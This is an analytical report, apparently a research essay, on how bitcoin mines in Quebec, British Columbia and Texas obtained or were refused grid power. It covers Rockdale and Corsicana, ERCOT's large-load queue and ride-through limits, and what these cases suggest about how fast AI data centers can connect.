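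The Régie de l'énergie (2019) set a 100-point system for choosing among applicants for the block, with 90 points for jobs, wages and investment per megawatt and 10 for reusing waste heat. A warehouse of identical machines scores poorly on these criteria. In November 2022 Hydro-Québec asked for an order suspending the allocation (Régie de l'énergie, 2023). About 270 MW was still due to go to miners, according to a statement quoted in Digital Money Box's *Hydro-Québec Looks to Suspend Power Distribution to Crypto Miners*, and the utility said energy and capacity were getting tight. Any mine of 50 kilowatts or more now needs the Quebec government's authorization, according to Hydro-Québec. In February 2026 the utility put mining's total consumption at around 115 MW, less than it had granted to its own mining customers by 2019.

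British Columbia went further, even though BC Hydro, the public utility, had told regulators in December 2021 that it expected to have surplus energy until about 2031. A year later, BC Hydro had requests from 21 mining projects for a total of 1,403 MW, according to the Government of British Columbia (2022). On December 21, 2022, the cabinet issued Order in Council 692, which instructed the utilities commission to suspend for 18 months BC Hydro's duty to connect new mines. The commission complied within a week. The suspension did not apply to seven operating mines and six well-advanced projects, totaling 273 MW, and other industries could connect as before.

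Conifex, a forestry company, lost its place in the queue for two sites of 150 MW each and sued. It argued that a utility may not refuse a customer because of what the customer does with the electricity. The trial judge rejected this argument, finding that miners differed from BC Hydro's other customers in how much power they wanted and in wanting it around the clock. Miners had requested 16 million MWh a year, enough for 1.5 million homes. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia dismissed Conifex's appeal in *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)* (2025).

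British Columbia's cabinet renewed the suspension for another 18 months in June 2024. In October 2025 it removed the end date, so the province's *Cryptocurrency Power Regulation* (2024) now permanently bans new connections for mines above a few megawatts.

### Would an AI company have got through?

Of these four places, only Kazakhstan was physically short of power when it acted. Plattsburgh could buy more electricity, but only at a higher price. Quebec's margins were shrinking, but it had chosen its cap years earlier. British Columbia wanted to save its surplus for electric cars, heat pumps and industries with more jobs. Even in Kazakhstan, officials chose to cut off miners because they thought the country gained little from them. Tokayev said, "We practically do not see financial returns."

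This suggests that an AI company would have had an easier time. It could have offered Plattsburgh the full market price of its electricity, and the expense would have been minor for it. Quebec's government now explicitly favors data centers over miners. According to The Canadian Press (2026), Hydro-Québec has proposed charging miners an average of 19.5 cents per kilowatt-hour and large data centers 13 cents, which is itself about double the usual price for big customers. The utility expects no growth in mining by 2035, but expects data centers to grow from about 200 MW to 1,000 MW. *Quebec shut the door on crypto* (Patriquin, 2026) describes the province as having flung the door wide open to AI.

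British Columbia will give AI data centers at most 300 MW over two years, plus whatever conventional data centers leave of their own 100 MW, under the Government of British Columbia's *Data Centre Facility and Hydrogen Production Facility Power Supply Regulation* (2026). Applicants must compete for the power, pay at least a minimum price and agree to curtailment. No request may exceed 145 MW. Conifex told BC Hydro in 2024 that it would serve AI customers instead of mining, but its sites, at 150 MW each, would be over that limit. The competition opened on January 30, 2026, and winners were to hear in September (Government of British Columbia, 2026), so selection alone was to take about eight months. Metal mines, gas projects and factories face no such limit. The province argues in *New legislation powers economy with clean energy, North Coast Transmission Line* (2025) that data centers generally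 bring fewer jobs and less revenue for the power they use, much the same complaint it had made about bitcoin miners.

New York has also become less welcoming. In July 2026 Governor Hochul paused permits for data centers of 50 MW or more, according to Misdary (2026), in *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center*. The owner of a bitcoin mine on Seneca Lake is asking for another 200 MW to convert it into a data center, and state officials would not say whether the pause applies. A stricter bill was on its way to the governor in December, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*. North Tonawanda extended its own moratorium for a year while it studied a plan to turn a mine into an AI data center, according to the television station WKBW. Plattsburgh is again considering restrictions. The City of Plattsburgh's *Local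 Law P-2 of 2026* (2026) proposed a moratorium on "high energy computing facilities", and a council vote on a version of the moratorium was due on October 15, according to Bradley (2026), in *Plattsburgh Common Council considering temporary moratorium on “certain high energy use facilities”*.

National government support would be of limited help, at least in the United States, where states generally regulate retail electricity sales. In Kazakhstan, neither money nor political support would have produced a spare gigawatt that January. A favored AI company could have kept its power if officials had cut off other customers, or it could have brought its own generators, but only the generators would have eased the shortage.

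An AI company would probably have paid enough to overcome the objections in Plattsburgh and Quebec, but would probably have got a few hundred megawatts at most in British Columbia. Political limits are weaker evidence of a lasting bottleneck than a missing power line would be. British Columbia's cabinet and regulator stopped 1,403 MW of projects in a week, and a government that badly wanted AI could let projects back into the queue about as quickly, though they would still need their studies and substations. Refusals also tend to be local. Miners who couldn't build in Plattsburgh or British Columbia could look for a site in Texas, and an AI company can do the same as long as some place with spare power will accept it.

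## Rockdale: two mines at a closed aluminum smelter

Rockdale, Texas, had spare power and badly wanted an employer. The town has fewer than 6,000 people and is about an hour's drive north of Austin. Alcoa once ran the world's largest aluminum smelter there. Smelters draw hundreds of megawatts day and night because they use electric current to separate aluminum from its ore. Alcoa began shutting down the smelter in 2008, according to FXStreet's *Industrial Bitcoin mining breathes new life into tiny Texan town* (2021). A nearby power plant closed in 2017. The two sites lost 1,700 jobs, according to Texas Public Radio.

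Two Bitcoin mines now operate on former Alcoa land. In 2024, EIA reported that their operators estimated each could need up to 500 MW. The combined 1,000 MW would be about a tenth of the mining capacity EIA found in the United States.

Local officials welcomed miners. When a company called Whinstone announced its mine in 2019, the county was already preparing a tax abatement. Whinstone's owner, Riot Blockchain (2022), told members of Congress that by early 2022 Whinstone had nearly 200 full-time employees and was the county's largest employer. That is less than one job per megawatt, which would have scored badly in Quebec, but Rockdale had few better offers.

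### Bitmain's slow start

Bitmain, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's mining machines, arrived first. In 2018 it planned to invest $500 million and bring 400 jobs. Then the price of bitcoin fell, and by the end of the year the plans "weren't fully realized" (The Texas Tribune, *Texas Republicans want to make the state the center of the cryptocurrency*, 2021).

Bitmain started work on an initial 25 MW in 2018 and kept building. On October 21, 2019, it announced the launch of a 50 MW mine that it was still constructing and could expand to more than 300 MW (Bitmain, 2019). The first stage took between 10 and 22 months, depending on when in 2018 the work began.

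Bitdeer, a Bitmain spinoff, later took over the mine. The mine was using 170 MW in April 2023, according to Earthjustice's *The Impacts of Cryptomining*. A Bitdeer results release from early 2025, carried by ChartMill, lists 563 MW at Rockdale as online and completed.

### Whinstone's fast one

Chad Harris, a former landscaper who was running a small, unprofitable mine in New Orleans, first visited Rockdale in July 2019. *Meet the ‘King of Bitcoin Mining’* (Tully, 2022) tells the story largely from Harris's account. Harris hoped to rent space from Bitmain, but the two couldn't agree, and Alcoa's old buildings lacked the open floors that racks of mining machines need. His main customer, a Japanese company, then gave him seven days to find another site. He sought 100 acres of empty woodland down the road, which Alcoa also owned.

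Harris's company signed a ten-year ground lease in October 2019 for about $888,000 a year, according to Whinstone US's accounts (2021). Construction was under way by November 1. The Rockdale Municipal Development District announced in *Whinstone US Breaks Ground to Build the World’s Largest Bitcoin Mining Facility* (2019) that the site would reach 300 MW in the first quarter of 2020 and 1 GW by the fourth.

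Harris and his partners soon sold Whinstone to a German company. On June 10, 2020, the new owner, Northern Data (2020), said the site had started up in the second quarter. Whinstone's revenue for the first quarter was only $10,209, which fits that date, since hardly any customers can have been mining there before April. The site therefore first got power five to eight months after the lease.

The electricity contracts came later than one would expect. In May 2020 Whinstone agreed to buy a fixed amount of power at a fixed price from the retailer TXU until April 2030. At the same time it signed a contract with Oncor, the local transmission company, to extend lines and substation equipment to the site. The wait for power would be six weeks at most if counted from those contracts, which is implausibly short. Oncor had probably started work earlier, or the first buildings ran on equipment that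 was already in place, so it is fairer to count from the lease.

Whinstone had developed 300 MW of capacity by April 2021, when Riot agreed to buy it, according to the Rockdale Reporter's *Firm signs agreement to acquire Rockdale-based Whinstone*. Riot completed the purchase on May 26 and began adding another 400 MW. In February 2022, it had about 350 MW and expected to reach 700 MW by June. Riot, later renamed Riot Platforms, finished the expansion in 2023, according to its annual filing for that year.

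| | Whinstone (Riot) | Bitmain (Bitdeer) |
|---|---|---|
| Land lease | October 2019 | On Alcoa land by 2018 |
| Construction begins | By November 1, 2019 | 2018 |
| Power supply | TXU and Oncor contracts, May 2020 | Bought from the ERCOT market, 2019 |
| First power | April to June 2020 | By October 2019 |
| Intermediate stage | 300 MW by April 2021 | 170 MW in use in April 2023 |
| Latest capacity | 700 MW, finished in 2023 | 563 MW, finished by early 2025 |
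| Months to first power | 5 to 8, from the lease | 10 to 22, from the start of construction |
| Average added per year | 170 to 215 MW | 80 to 90 MW, or more if finished earlier |

Each yearly average is the latest capacity divided by the time since the lease or the start of construction. The averages are ranges because the companies gave only the year for some dates.

Capacity counts as developed once the buildings and electrical equipment are ready, and actual use lags behind it. In the letter to Congress, Riot put its demand on the Texas grid at about 250 MW, compared with 350 MW of developed capacity. Earthjustice puts demand at 450 MW in April 2023. The mine's use grew by roughly 130 MW a year, and this is a better figure to compare with the national estimates of energized load than the growth in developed capacity.

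Company forecasts for Rockdale were too high by a factor of about three at first and five later. Northern Data still expected a gigawatt by the end of 2020 and planned for 3.6 GW by 2023. The site had 300 MW in April 2021 and 700 MW in 2023.

The two mines had similar access to the grid, so grid access can't explain most of the difference in how fast they were built. Bitmain had a head start of at least a year but cut back when the price of bitcoin fell. Harris built through the same slump because he had a customer who would pay for part of the construction. Riot was probably delayed by its buildings rather than by the grid. It had expanded the substation to 700 MW by the end of 2021, but the buildings took until 2023.

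### What the smelter left behind

Whinstone built Riot's mine on bare land, with new buildings, a new substation and new machines. The site now has seven buildings, each with 35 to 50 transformers. *Cryptocurrency in Texas* (Green and Kazi, 2022), an article published by the state comptroller, incorrectly describes the mine as occupying the old smelter.

Whinstone mostly inherited its position on the grid. A 138,000-volt network ran just outside the property, and Harris's crew built the link to it. Whinstone also got a single landlord with spare land, and a water supply under an agreement tied to the ground lease. Old environmental permits were probably of little use, since a mine that buys its power from the grid burns no fuel.

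The mines saved time by inheriting the smelter's transmission lines, because building new lines is the slowest step in connecting a large customer. With lines already built for a similar customer, engineers are likely to find fewer overloads in their studies, and the work shrinks to a short extension and a substation. But Rockdale lost a power plant as well as a smelter, so some of the electricity that once came from next door now has to come from farther away, and engineers still have to check that the grid can deliver it.

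To start running in eight months, the mine needed a substation quickly as well as spare lines. Harris told Tully that a ready-made substation would have taken 16 to 18 months to arrive, so his team bought the parts and built one in a couple of months. He also ordered large numbers of transformers in August 2019, two months before he had a lease. If he had waited for the lease and then ordered a ready-made substation, it would have arrived between February and April 2021, most of a year after the mine opened. This speed helped only because the site already had lines, which would have taken the utility years to build.

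Rockdale shows that a site with spare transmission, though not necessarily a typical one, can go from lease to first power in well under a year if someone is willing to take a risk on equipment. Harris also had good timing, because he placed his first orders before the pandemic disrupted supply chains. He says suppliers kept filling Whinstone's orders first because it paid early.

### Power plants with little to do

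Other miners set up at power plants. EIA found that five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania generated more electricity after miners arrived and used a larger share of it on site to power the mines.

Unlike the miners at Rockdale, a miner beside an idle generator gets spare generation as well as a spare connection, and some of the electricity may never cross the public grid. If the plant would otherwise have been off, running it adds most of the supply the mine needs, which helps with the kind of peak-hour shortage that Kazakhstan was unprepared for. A plant already running at full output has no extra supply to add. EIA mentions a new mine in Pennsylvania that takes power directly from an adjacent nuclear plant. Nuclear plants normally run at full output, so other customers have to replace whatever the mine uses.

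A mine that relies on one small power plant can't grow beyond that plant's output. Greenidge, which mines at its own plant on Seneca Lake in New York, had ordered another 22,500 machines by October 2021 and was looking for sites elsewhere. It agreed to pay $15 million for a 175-acre site owned by LSC Communications, a printing company, and signed up for a development pipeline of at least 2,000 MW in Texas, according to S&P Global's *Bitcoin miner Greenidge enters deal for at least 2,000 MW of capacity* (2021). Such a pipeline is a list of possible projects, which can shrink considerably, as Rockdale shows.

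Reviving old power plants can also be dirty. Physics Today (2024) cites a Greenpeace report which found that demand from miners had kept some coal plants open that were due to close, and had led others to reopen. An AI company could do the same, but it would face the same objections and need a plant that can still run reliably around the clock.

### How many Rockdales are there?

EIA counted mines but not the unused grid connections that might attract them. There could be many of these, since the United States has closed many coal plants, mills and smelters, but a list of closures would overstate the number. New power plants and factories have taken over some of the old connections, and lines that once carried a generator's output may need new studies before a large customer can draw power through them at peak demand.

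The other difficulty is that mines are usually much smaller than Rockdale's two, which have a combined capacity of 1,263 MW. The 101 mines with a known capacity on EIA's list averaged about 100 MW. Supplying the 50 GW that Anthropic expects the American AI sector to need by 2028 would take about forty sites the size of Rockdale, or five hundred of average size. Even if five hundred exist, somebody would have to find them, negotiate for them and connect them, and some kinds of AI training work better with the chips in one place.

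Both Rockdale mines have also stopped growing, at least for now. At the time of the sale in 2021, Whinstone said it could add 450 MW, for a total of 750 MW. It reached 700 MW in 2023, and The Energy Mag's *Riot Stock Jumps 12% as AMD Deal Anchors Texas AI Data Center* (2026) gave the same figure for the site's grid connection in January 2026. Riot built its next mine at Corsicana, on a new connection. Bitdeer wants another 179 MW at Rockdale, but its results for the second quarter of 2026 still listed that expansion as "in planning" (Bitdeer, 2026). This pattern is consistent with a site that has spare grid capacity, where the first several hundred megawatts can be added quickly but further growth has to wait for the grid, as it does elsewhere.

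Land prices suggest that good sites are now scarce. Whinstone's 2019 rent was about $8,900 per acre per year. In 2026 Bitdeer paid $100 million for 200 acres next to its mine, according to *Bitdeer Acquires 200 Acres In Milam County, Texas* (Oladimeji, 2026). That is $500,000 per acre, or about 56 years of rent at the 2019 rate. Bitdeer had its own reason to pay a lot, because owning the land removed the risk that a landlord would refuse to renew its lease. But it also stressed the value of the transmission lines and substations already serving the site, and other buyers, including SoftBank, have taken parts of the old Alcoa property.

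AI companies are now taking over the grid connections that miners took over from Alcoa. In January 2026 Riot leased 25 MW of computing capacity to the chipmaker AMD, in existing buildings that Riot would refit for about $3.6 million per megawatt, and said it intended to convert all 700 MW over time. It has since leased another 191 MW to a leading AI lab in a 20-year deal worth about $9.1 billion, according to Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease*. That lease runs until June 2048, which implies that the full 20-year term starts around mid-2028, though some capacity may arrive earlier. The site has had its power since 2023, so any wait for the remaining capacity would be mainly for buildings and equipment.

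## Corsicana: a gigawatt mine with a new grid connection

Riot's second large Texas mine took longer to get power than its first. It is in Corsicana, a small city about 50 miles south of Dallas, on land that had no grid connection left over from an old factory. Riot announced plans for a 1 GW mine there in April 2022 and expected to start mining in July 2023, but the site didn't get power until April 2024.

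Corsicana took 24 months from announcement to first power, compared with 15 months planned and five to eight months from the lease at Rockdale. The real gap between the two sites is probably larger, because companies tend to announce a project only after they have found land and talked to the utility. But the lack of an old grid connection doesn't explain all of the difference, because Riot was buying equipment after the pandemic had disrupted supply chains, while Harris had placed his first Rockdale orders before the pandemic.

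Two years is also much less than the five to fifteen that major new grid infrastructure can take, so the existing transmission network near Corsicana must have had a lot of spare capacity, at least for the first phase of 400 MW. A miner that picked the right site could therefore get a large new connection in about two years without taking over one from a smelter.

| Stage | Planned date | What happened |
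|---|---|---|
| 1 GW site announced | | April 2022 |
| First power | July 2023 | April 2024 |
| Another 600 MW of mining | After the first 400 MW | Riot halted it in January 2025 to look for AI tenants |
| First two AI buildings, 112 MW | First quarter of 2027 | Riot later leased the whole site to one tenant |
| First 400 MW for the AI tenant | September 2027 | Not yet due |
| Next 200 MW | January 2028 | Not yet due |
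| Last 310 MW | July 2028 | Not yet due |

### Turning the site over to AI

By the autumn of 2025, Riot had approval for the full gigawatt, according to its *RIOT Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). That October, Riot Platforms (2025) announced that it had bought another 67 acres next door and finished a design that would turn the entire site into a data center campus. The first two buildings were to provide 112 MW of "critical IT capacity", meaning power for the computers but not for cooling. Riot budgeted $214 million for the basic structures, or about $1.9 million per megawatt.

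Riot was building without a tenant at that point. *Riot Platforms Soars 20% on Earnings and $28 Billion Corsicana AI Lease* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Riot disclosed a nonbinding letter of intent with a single company for the full site on August 10, 2026, and announced a signed 15-year lease with an unnamed AI lab on November 4. The lease covers 910 MW of IT capacity, which leaves only 90 MW of the approved gigawatt for cooling and everything else, so the mine will presumably have to close as the data centers fill up.

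The rent averages about $1.8 billion a year, according to 品傳媒's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026). Riot's mining revenue from all its sites was $116 million in the third quarter of 2026, or $464 million at an annual rate. One AI tenant at one site will pay nearly four times what the whole company was earning from mining. The rent comes to about $226 per megawatt-hour of IT capacity when spread over every hour of the year, and the tenant also pays most of the operating costs. A miner with a 21-joule machine could afford only about $125 per megawatt-hour for electricity, even with bitcoin at $105,000. Part of the AI rent pays for much more expensive buildings, but the difference still helps explain why Riot wanted to stop mining there.

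In August 2026, Riot's chief executive, Jason Les, described the company's power capacity as "fully approved and energized" (Riot Platforms, 2026). He was speaking of all Riot's sites together and called their capacity "multi-gigawatt-scale", although the two Texas sites total only 1.7 GW. If "fully approved and energized" is true of Corsicana, the whole connection was live a little over four years after the announcement.

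The tenant still has to wait for buildings. The first 400 MW is due ten months after the lease and the last 310 MW twenty months after it. No capacity is due before September 2027, although Riot had earlier expected to finish its first two buildings by March of that year. On the new schedule, the site will reach its planned size more than six years after the announcement. Much of that time is due to Riot's decision to give up the second phase of mining and wait for a richer customer.

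### How a dip in voltage becomes a surplus of power

Even a live connection with full approval may not deliver full power. The difficulty at Corsicana is what would happen if many large loads in the same part of Texas disconnected at once. It starts with something ordinary, such as lightning striking a transmission line:

1. The strike causes a fault, in which current escapes to the ground or between wires. Voltage drops sharply nearby and less sharply farther away.
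2. Protective equipment cuts off the faulty section, typically within about a tenth of a second, and voltage recovers.
3. Some computing equipment has already disconnected. A common industry guideline expects computer power supplies to survive a total loss of voltage for only about 20 milliseconds. Data centers with backup systems may switch over to batteries, which protects the computers but looks the same to the grid as if they had shut down.
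4. Power plants are still producing electricity for customers who are no longer taking it. The surplus energy speeds up the plants' spinning generators.
5. The grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz) in the United States, rises with the generators' speed. If it rises too far, other power plants disconnect to protect themselves, and the operator may go from having too much power to having too little.

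Ride-through is the ability to stay connected in step 3.

A simple equation gives the speed of step 5. If *P* is the lost load in gigawatts and *E* is the energy stored in the spinning machines, in gigawatt-seconds, then the frequency initially rises by

60 × *P* / (2*E*) hertz per second.

If 3.2 GW of load disconnects while the machines hold 150 gigawatt-seconds, frequency starts rising at 0.64 Hz per second. Plants automatically reduce their output in response, but they have only a second or two before the change becomes serious. The same loss raises frequency faster when fewer conventional plants are running, because *E* is smaller.

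Texas had a smaller loss of this kind in December 2022, when a transformer failed at a substation in West Texas and nearly 400 mines, data centers and oil and gas sites disconnected without warning. This left a surplus of nearly 1,700 MW, about 5% of demand on the Texas grid at the time, and 112 MW of generation shut down, according to ERCOT figures quoted by McLaughlin (2026). No other customers lost power. A loss of 3,200 MW at the same hour would have been about 9% of demand.

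ERCOT treats 3,200 MW as the most load the Texas grid can lose at once while keeping its frequency stable. More load than that can disconnect at once, as about 3.8 GW did on July 22, 2026, in the PJM grid, which covers all or part of 13 states in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. PJM's experience is poor evidence that Texas could safely lose as much. PJM shares its frequency with nearly all of the eastern United States, so it has far more spinning machinery to absorb a shock than Texas, which runs a separate grid.

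### The limit on Corsicana's group

In 2026 ERCOT simulated faults around Texas to see how much large load would disconnect after each. It found four groups of sites that could each lose more than 3,200 MW. Two are in West Texas and two in north and north-central Texas, according to *Interim LL VRT Assessment Update*, a presentation by ERCOT engineers Cheng and Huang (2026). The groups are regional because one fault has to lower the voltage at all of a group's sites at once.

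The simulations assumed that every customer was using its full approved capacity, which is far from true today. Each of the four groups was operating below 3,200 MW when ERCOT published its *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) on June 26. If a group exceeds that level, or ERCOT expects it to, ERCOT may impose an Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit. Exceeding such a limit risks instability or outages that spread across a wide area.

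Riot's mine is in a group with 5,465 MW of approved capacity, according to EconoTimes' *ERCOT Plan Could Restrict Riot’s Texas Bitcoin Mine* (2026), which is based partly on Riot's third-quarter 2026 report. The group's demand peaked at 1,615 MW in September 2026, or 30% of its approved capacity. Controls begin when the group's demand reaches about 2,500 MW and cap it at 2,720 MW. That cap is exactly 85% of ERCOT's 3,200 MW threshold, so ERCOT seems to have left a 15% margin.

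The group could therefore use only half of its approved capacity at a time. Once demand nears the limit, each transmission company must keep its customers at or below assigned levels, so Riot's tenant could lose power because a neighbor had switched on more machines.

The controls had not come into use by November 4, and the group's load can still grow before triggering them, but Corsicana alone could account for most of that growth. If the mine was drawing 400 MW when the group hit its September peak, taking the site to 1,000 MW would raise the group's load to 2,215 MW. Less than 300 MW of growth elsewhere in the group would then trigger the controls. Riot's last delivery is due in July 2028, and its neighbors also have approved projects to finish.

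How ERCOT divides the limit could matter as much as the limit itself. EconoTimes reports that ERCOT bases each customer's share on recent consumption. If shares are proportional, a 400 MW mine in a group drawing 1,615 MW would get about a quarter of the 2,720 MW ceiling, or 670 MW. That is more than the mine needs but a third less than the AI campus would want. A site that shut down its mine long before the new buildings opened could end up with an even smaller share, so a landlord would have a reason to keep the old machines running until the buildings were ready.

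Since February 2026, ERCOT has also required every planned large load to go through a quarterly stability assessment before asking for its first power. If a new load could push potential losses past 3,200 MW, ERCOT will energize it only with an operating limit in place. This connects the customer sooner than waiting for a complete fix would, but the customer may not be able to use all of its approved megawatts. The assessment is separate from the studies and approvals in ERCOT's queue, so a customer can clear all of those and still face an operating limit.

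### New rules and old equipment

By early July 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas had approved a standard requiring new equipment at large loads to stay on through grid disturbances (ERCOT, 2026). Under a separate state law, ERCOT has built software called the Large Load Curtailment Manager.

Riot says its existing operations at Corsicana are exempt from the newer voltage and frequency ride-through requirements. The exemption spares Riot from refitting machines that it may soon remove, but the mine is still part of the group. The exemption may not extend to the AI buildings, since Riot's statement covers only existing operations.

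Exempting old loads can leave less room for new ones. If the mines and data centers already running in a group would all disconnect in a fault, and the rules let them stay as they are, they use up part of the 2,720 MW limit before a new customer arrives. Their owners have little reason to pay for better equipment until the limit binds, and even then each would prefer that someone else paid.

National rules are further behind. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, has issued recommendations for large computing loads and asked for replies by August 3, 2026. It was still taking comments on mandatory standards, with another draft due in mid-August, according to *Large Load Development* by Texas RE, which monitors compliance with NERC's standards in Texas.

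### Can better equipment solve it?

The industry replies that this is an equipment problem, which companies can fix without waiting for new transmission lines. ERCOT's June notice supports them, attributing the potential losses mainly to computing loads that can't ride through a dip in voltage. A data center that stays connected adds nothing to the sudden surplus, however much power it uses. In principle, Corsicana's group could run at its full 5,465 MW, as long as no more than about half of it would disconnect in any one fault.

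The cheapest way to do this is to change the settings on backup systems that disconnect from the grid sooner than they need to or stay disconnected until a technician resets them. Where the hardware is too sensitive, the owner can install power supplies that tolerate deeper voltage dips, or put batteries between the grid and the computers. Utilities can also add synchronous condensers, large spinning machines that produce no energy but help hold up the voltage nearby. Changing settings might take weeks, while ordering, building and installing large electrical machines could take years.

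The cost of ride-through equipment is unlikely to be decisive for an AI company. Construction at Corsicana should cost about $6 million per megawatt of IT capacity, or $5.5 billion in all, according to 品傳媒. If the equipment added 5%, which is only an assumption, it would cost $275 million, or less than two months' rent. The tenant has a strong incentive to pay, because it owes rent on all 910 MW whether or not it uses them, and idle chips would cost it even more. Its buildings don't exist yet, so the engineers can specify suitable equipment from the start, and the work may add little to the schedule if the parts arrive with everything else.

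Old mines are harder to refit. A miner earning far less per megawatt than an AI company would struggle to justify new power equipment for machines it expects to scrap in a few years. An AI company that needed room on the grid might pay neighboring miners to refit their mines, or buy them out and replace the machines.

Either way, ERCOT has to be convinced that the equipment will work. It relies on computer models of each site to predict which sites would disconnect, and Texas RE lists new requirements for submitting and reviewing those models among the rules under development. A company that installs good equipment but can't demonstrate how it behaves might still be subject to the group limit, at least until a disturbance such as a lightning strike provides data on its performance.

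## The Texas connection queue from 2022 to the 2026 pause

When Riot announced its Corsicana mine in April 2022, ERCOT had just set up a process for reviewing customers of that size. By August 2026, customers were asking ERCOT for more than five times as much power as Texas had ever used at once, and the governor ordered a halt to new data center connections. Most of the projects behind those requests will probably never be built, so the size of the queue is a poor guide to how much load is coming or how long a serious project has to wait.

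### Why miners chose Texas

Miners could start quickly in Texas partly because no one had to secure generation for them first. Across most of the state, large customers choose among competing electricity retailers, and the local transmission company only has to provide the connection. Unlike miners in Quebec, Whinstone and Bitmain did not have to wait for a regulator to approve a special rate. The connection studies cover the wires, and Texas relies on market prices to attract enough power plants. This saves time at first, but everyone on the grid shares the risk if demand grows faster than supply, as it did in Kazakhstan.

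Texas power prices also vary widely, which suits a customer that can switch off. Suppose electricity costs $25 per megawatt-hour for all but 200 hours of the year and $1,000 in the other 200. A factory that runs all year pays an average of about $47 per megawatt-hour. A miner that shuts down for the expensive hours pays $25 and loses about 2% of the year's output.

Leading Texas Republicans also wanted the state to become the center of the industry, and Rockdale's county was preparing a tax abatement for Whinstone before the company had a building. Texas had 11% of American hashrate at the end of 2021. By early 2024 it had about 2.7 GW of mining capacity, roughly a quarter of what EIA had identified nationwide.

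### ERCOT's interim process

Bitcoin mines created a problem for grid planners because they went up fast. A factory or refinery takes years to build, which gives planners plenty of warning. Whinstone got its first power within eight months of signing a lease, then added hundreds of megawatts in a year. Enough projects like that could overload lines before the next round of planning accounted for them.

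In March 2022 ERCOT introduced an interim process for sites of 75 MW or more. It required studies by the local transmission company, ERCOT's approval of those studies, and a separate approval before the customer drew power. ERCOT's reviews were a small part of the wait, taking at most eight weeks under the rules of late 2025. Riot's Corsicana site, which was at an early stage when the process began, got its first power two years after Riot announced the site.

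This one-at-a-time approach suited a queue of 40 to 50 projects, according to *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026), a Texas Tribune article on ABC13 Houston. ERCOT received 225 new requests in 2025 alone. It closed the process on July 10, 2026, as it announced in *Details for ending the Large Load Interconnection Study process under PGRR115* (2026).

### What customers asked for and what they used

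The totals below are all for requests to ERCOT. The last two come from ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) and the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

| Date | Requests | Type of customer |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in 2023 | 41 GW | Mining only, with studies approved for 9 GW |
| End of 2024 | 63 GW | All large loads |
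| November 2025 | About 226 GW | About 73% data centers, 8.8% mining |
| Mid-2026 | More than 438 GW | Nearly 90% data centers |
| August 2026 | About 474 GW | About 90% data centers |

On these figures, mining requests fell from 41 GW to about 20 GW, while data center requests reached 165 GW in November 2025 and 427 GW in August 2026. Some miners had begun to describe the same sites as data centers, and the 2023 figure may not use the same definitions as the later ones, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that miners gave up on half their sites.

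The data center total is hard to take literally because it is about fourteen times the global AI data center capacity that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025, and more than eight times what Anthropic expects the American AI sector to need by 2028. ERCOT's forecasts have become just as hard to take literally. In April 2026 it published a preliminary forecast of 367,790 MW of peak demand in 2032, including more than 250,000 MW from large loads. ABC13 Houston reports that ERCOT itself says forecasts like this are wrong because so many data centers request a connection prematurely.

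Demand on the Texas grid peaked at a record 85,508 MW on August 10, 2023, and that record still stood in mid-2026. The queue grew roughly tenfold without the peak rising. This is limited evidence that the queued projects weren't being built, because miners tend to switch off on the hot afternoons that set records, and the weather varies from year to year.

The group of sites that includes Corsicana allows a more direct comparison. At the September 2026 peak, its customers were using only 30% of their approved megawatts. Some of the unused megawatts were for unfinished buildings, and some were for customers who had asked for room to grow.

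### How many requests become running sites?

Texas had 2.7 GW of mining capacity in early 2024, just under 7% of the 41 GW that miners had requested and 30% of the 9 GW for which ERCOT had approved studies. These rough percentages are the closest available figures to a completion rate for mining projects.

The two numbers don't cover the same mines. The 2.7 GW includes the older parts of Rockdale, which had power before ERCOT's process existed, and could include mines too small for that process. Leaving these out would lower the rate. But many of the projects behind the 41 GW had only had a year or two to get built. The total for operating mines in early 2024 included nothing from Corsicana, which got its first 400 MW soon afterwards. A gigawatt request also counts in full from the first day, even if the customer plans to reach it over five years.

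Later growth can't have raised the rate much. American mines were drawing about 8 GW in December 2025, which would be less than 20% of the 41 GW even if all of them were in Texas. The main exception is sites that miners requested and then turned over to AI, which count as completed connections but not as mines.

Connection requests can also lapse without being refused. Miners had good reason to abandon projects when bitcoin's price fell in 2022, as Bitmain had done at Rockdale in 2018. Some developers request power at several sites but intend to build at only one. A company that requests a gigawatt at each of five sites and builds at one has a completion rate of 20%, even though it built everything it intended to.

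Even at a 7% completion rate, about 31 GW of the 474 GW in the current queue would be built. That is more than a third of Texas's record peak demand and roughly the capacity of all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025. The true rate could be higher, because AI companies have more money than miners and aren't betting on the price of bitcoin, or lower, if the AI boom has attracted more speculators than mining did.

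EIA had the same difficulty with a much shorter forecast. It expected large flexible loads in Texas, which were at first mostly mines, to use 54 TWh in 2025, an average of 6.2 GW. The state's 2.7 GW of mines would have used less than half of that even if they had run every hour of the year. If Texas still had about a quarter of American mining at the end of 2025, its mines were drawing around 2 GW, or 18 TWh at an annual rate. Even if it had half, the figure would be only 35 TWh. Data centers in the same category would have had to use the rest, which seems unlikely because most were still under construction. The forecast was probably much too high, but the exact error can't be calculated without a measured total for the category.

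### Senate Bill 6: making a place in line cost something

Until recently, joining the queue required little more than filling out an information form, according to ABC13 Houston. Matthew Boms of the Texas Advanced Energy Business Alliance, a trade group, said speculators were joining without doing the work of financing and permitting a real project. They have an incentive to join because a place in the queue costs almost nothing, and a site with approved power can be very valuable to an AI company.

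Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, gave regulators several ways to discourage this. It created disclosure and curtailment duties for customers of 75 MW or more, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. A version of the bill set a flat fee of at least $100,000 for the first study and called for a way to make customers show that they control their site. The disclosure rules target duplicates by requiring developers to tell the utility about substantially similar requests elsewhere. Developers must also describe their backup generators.

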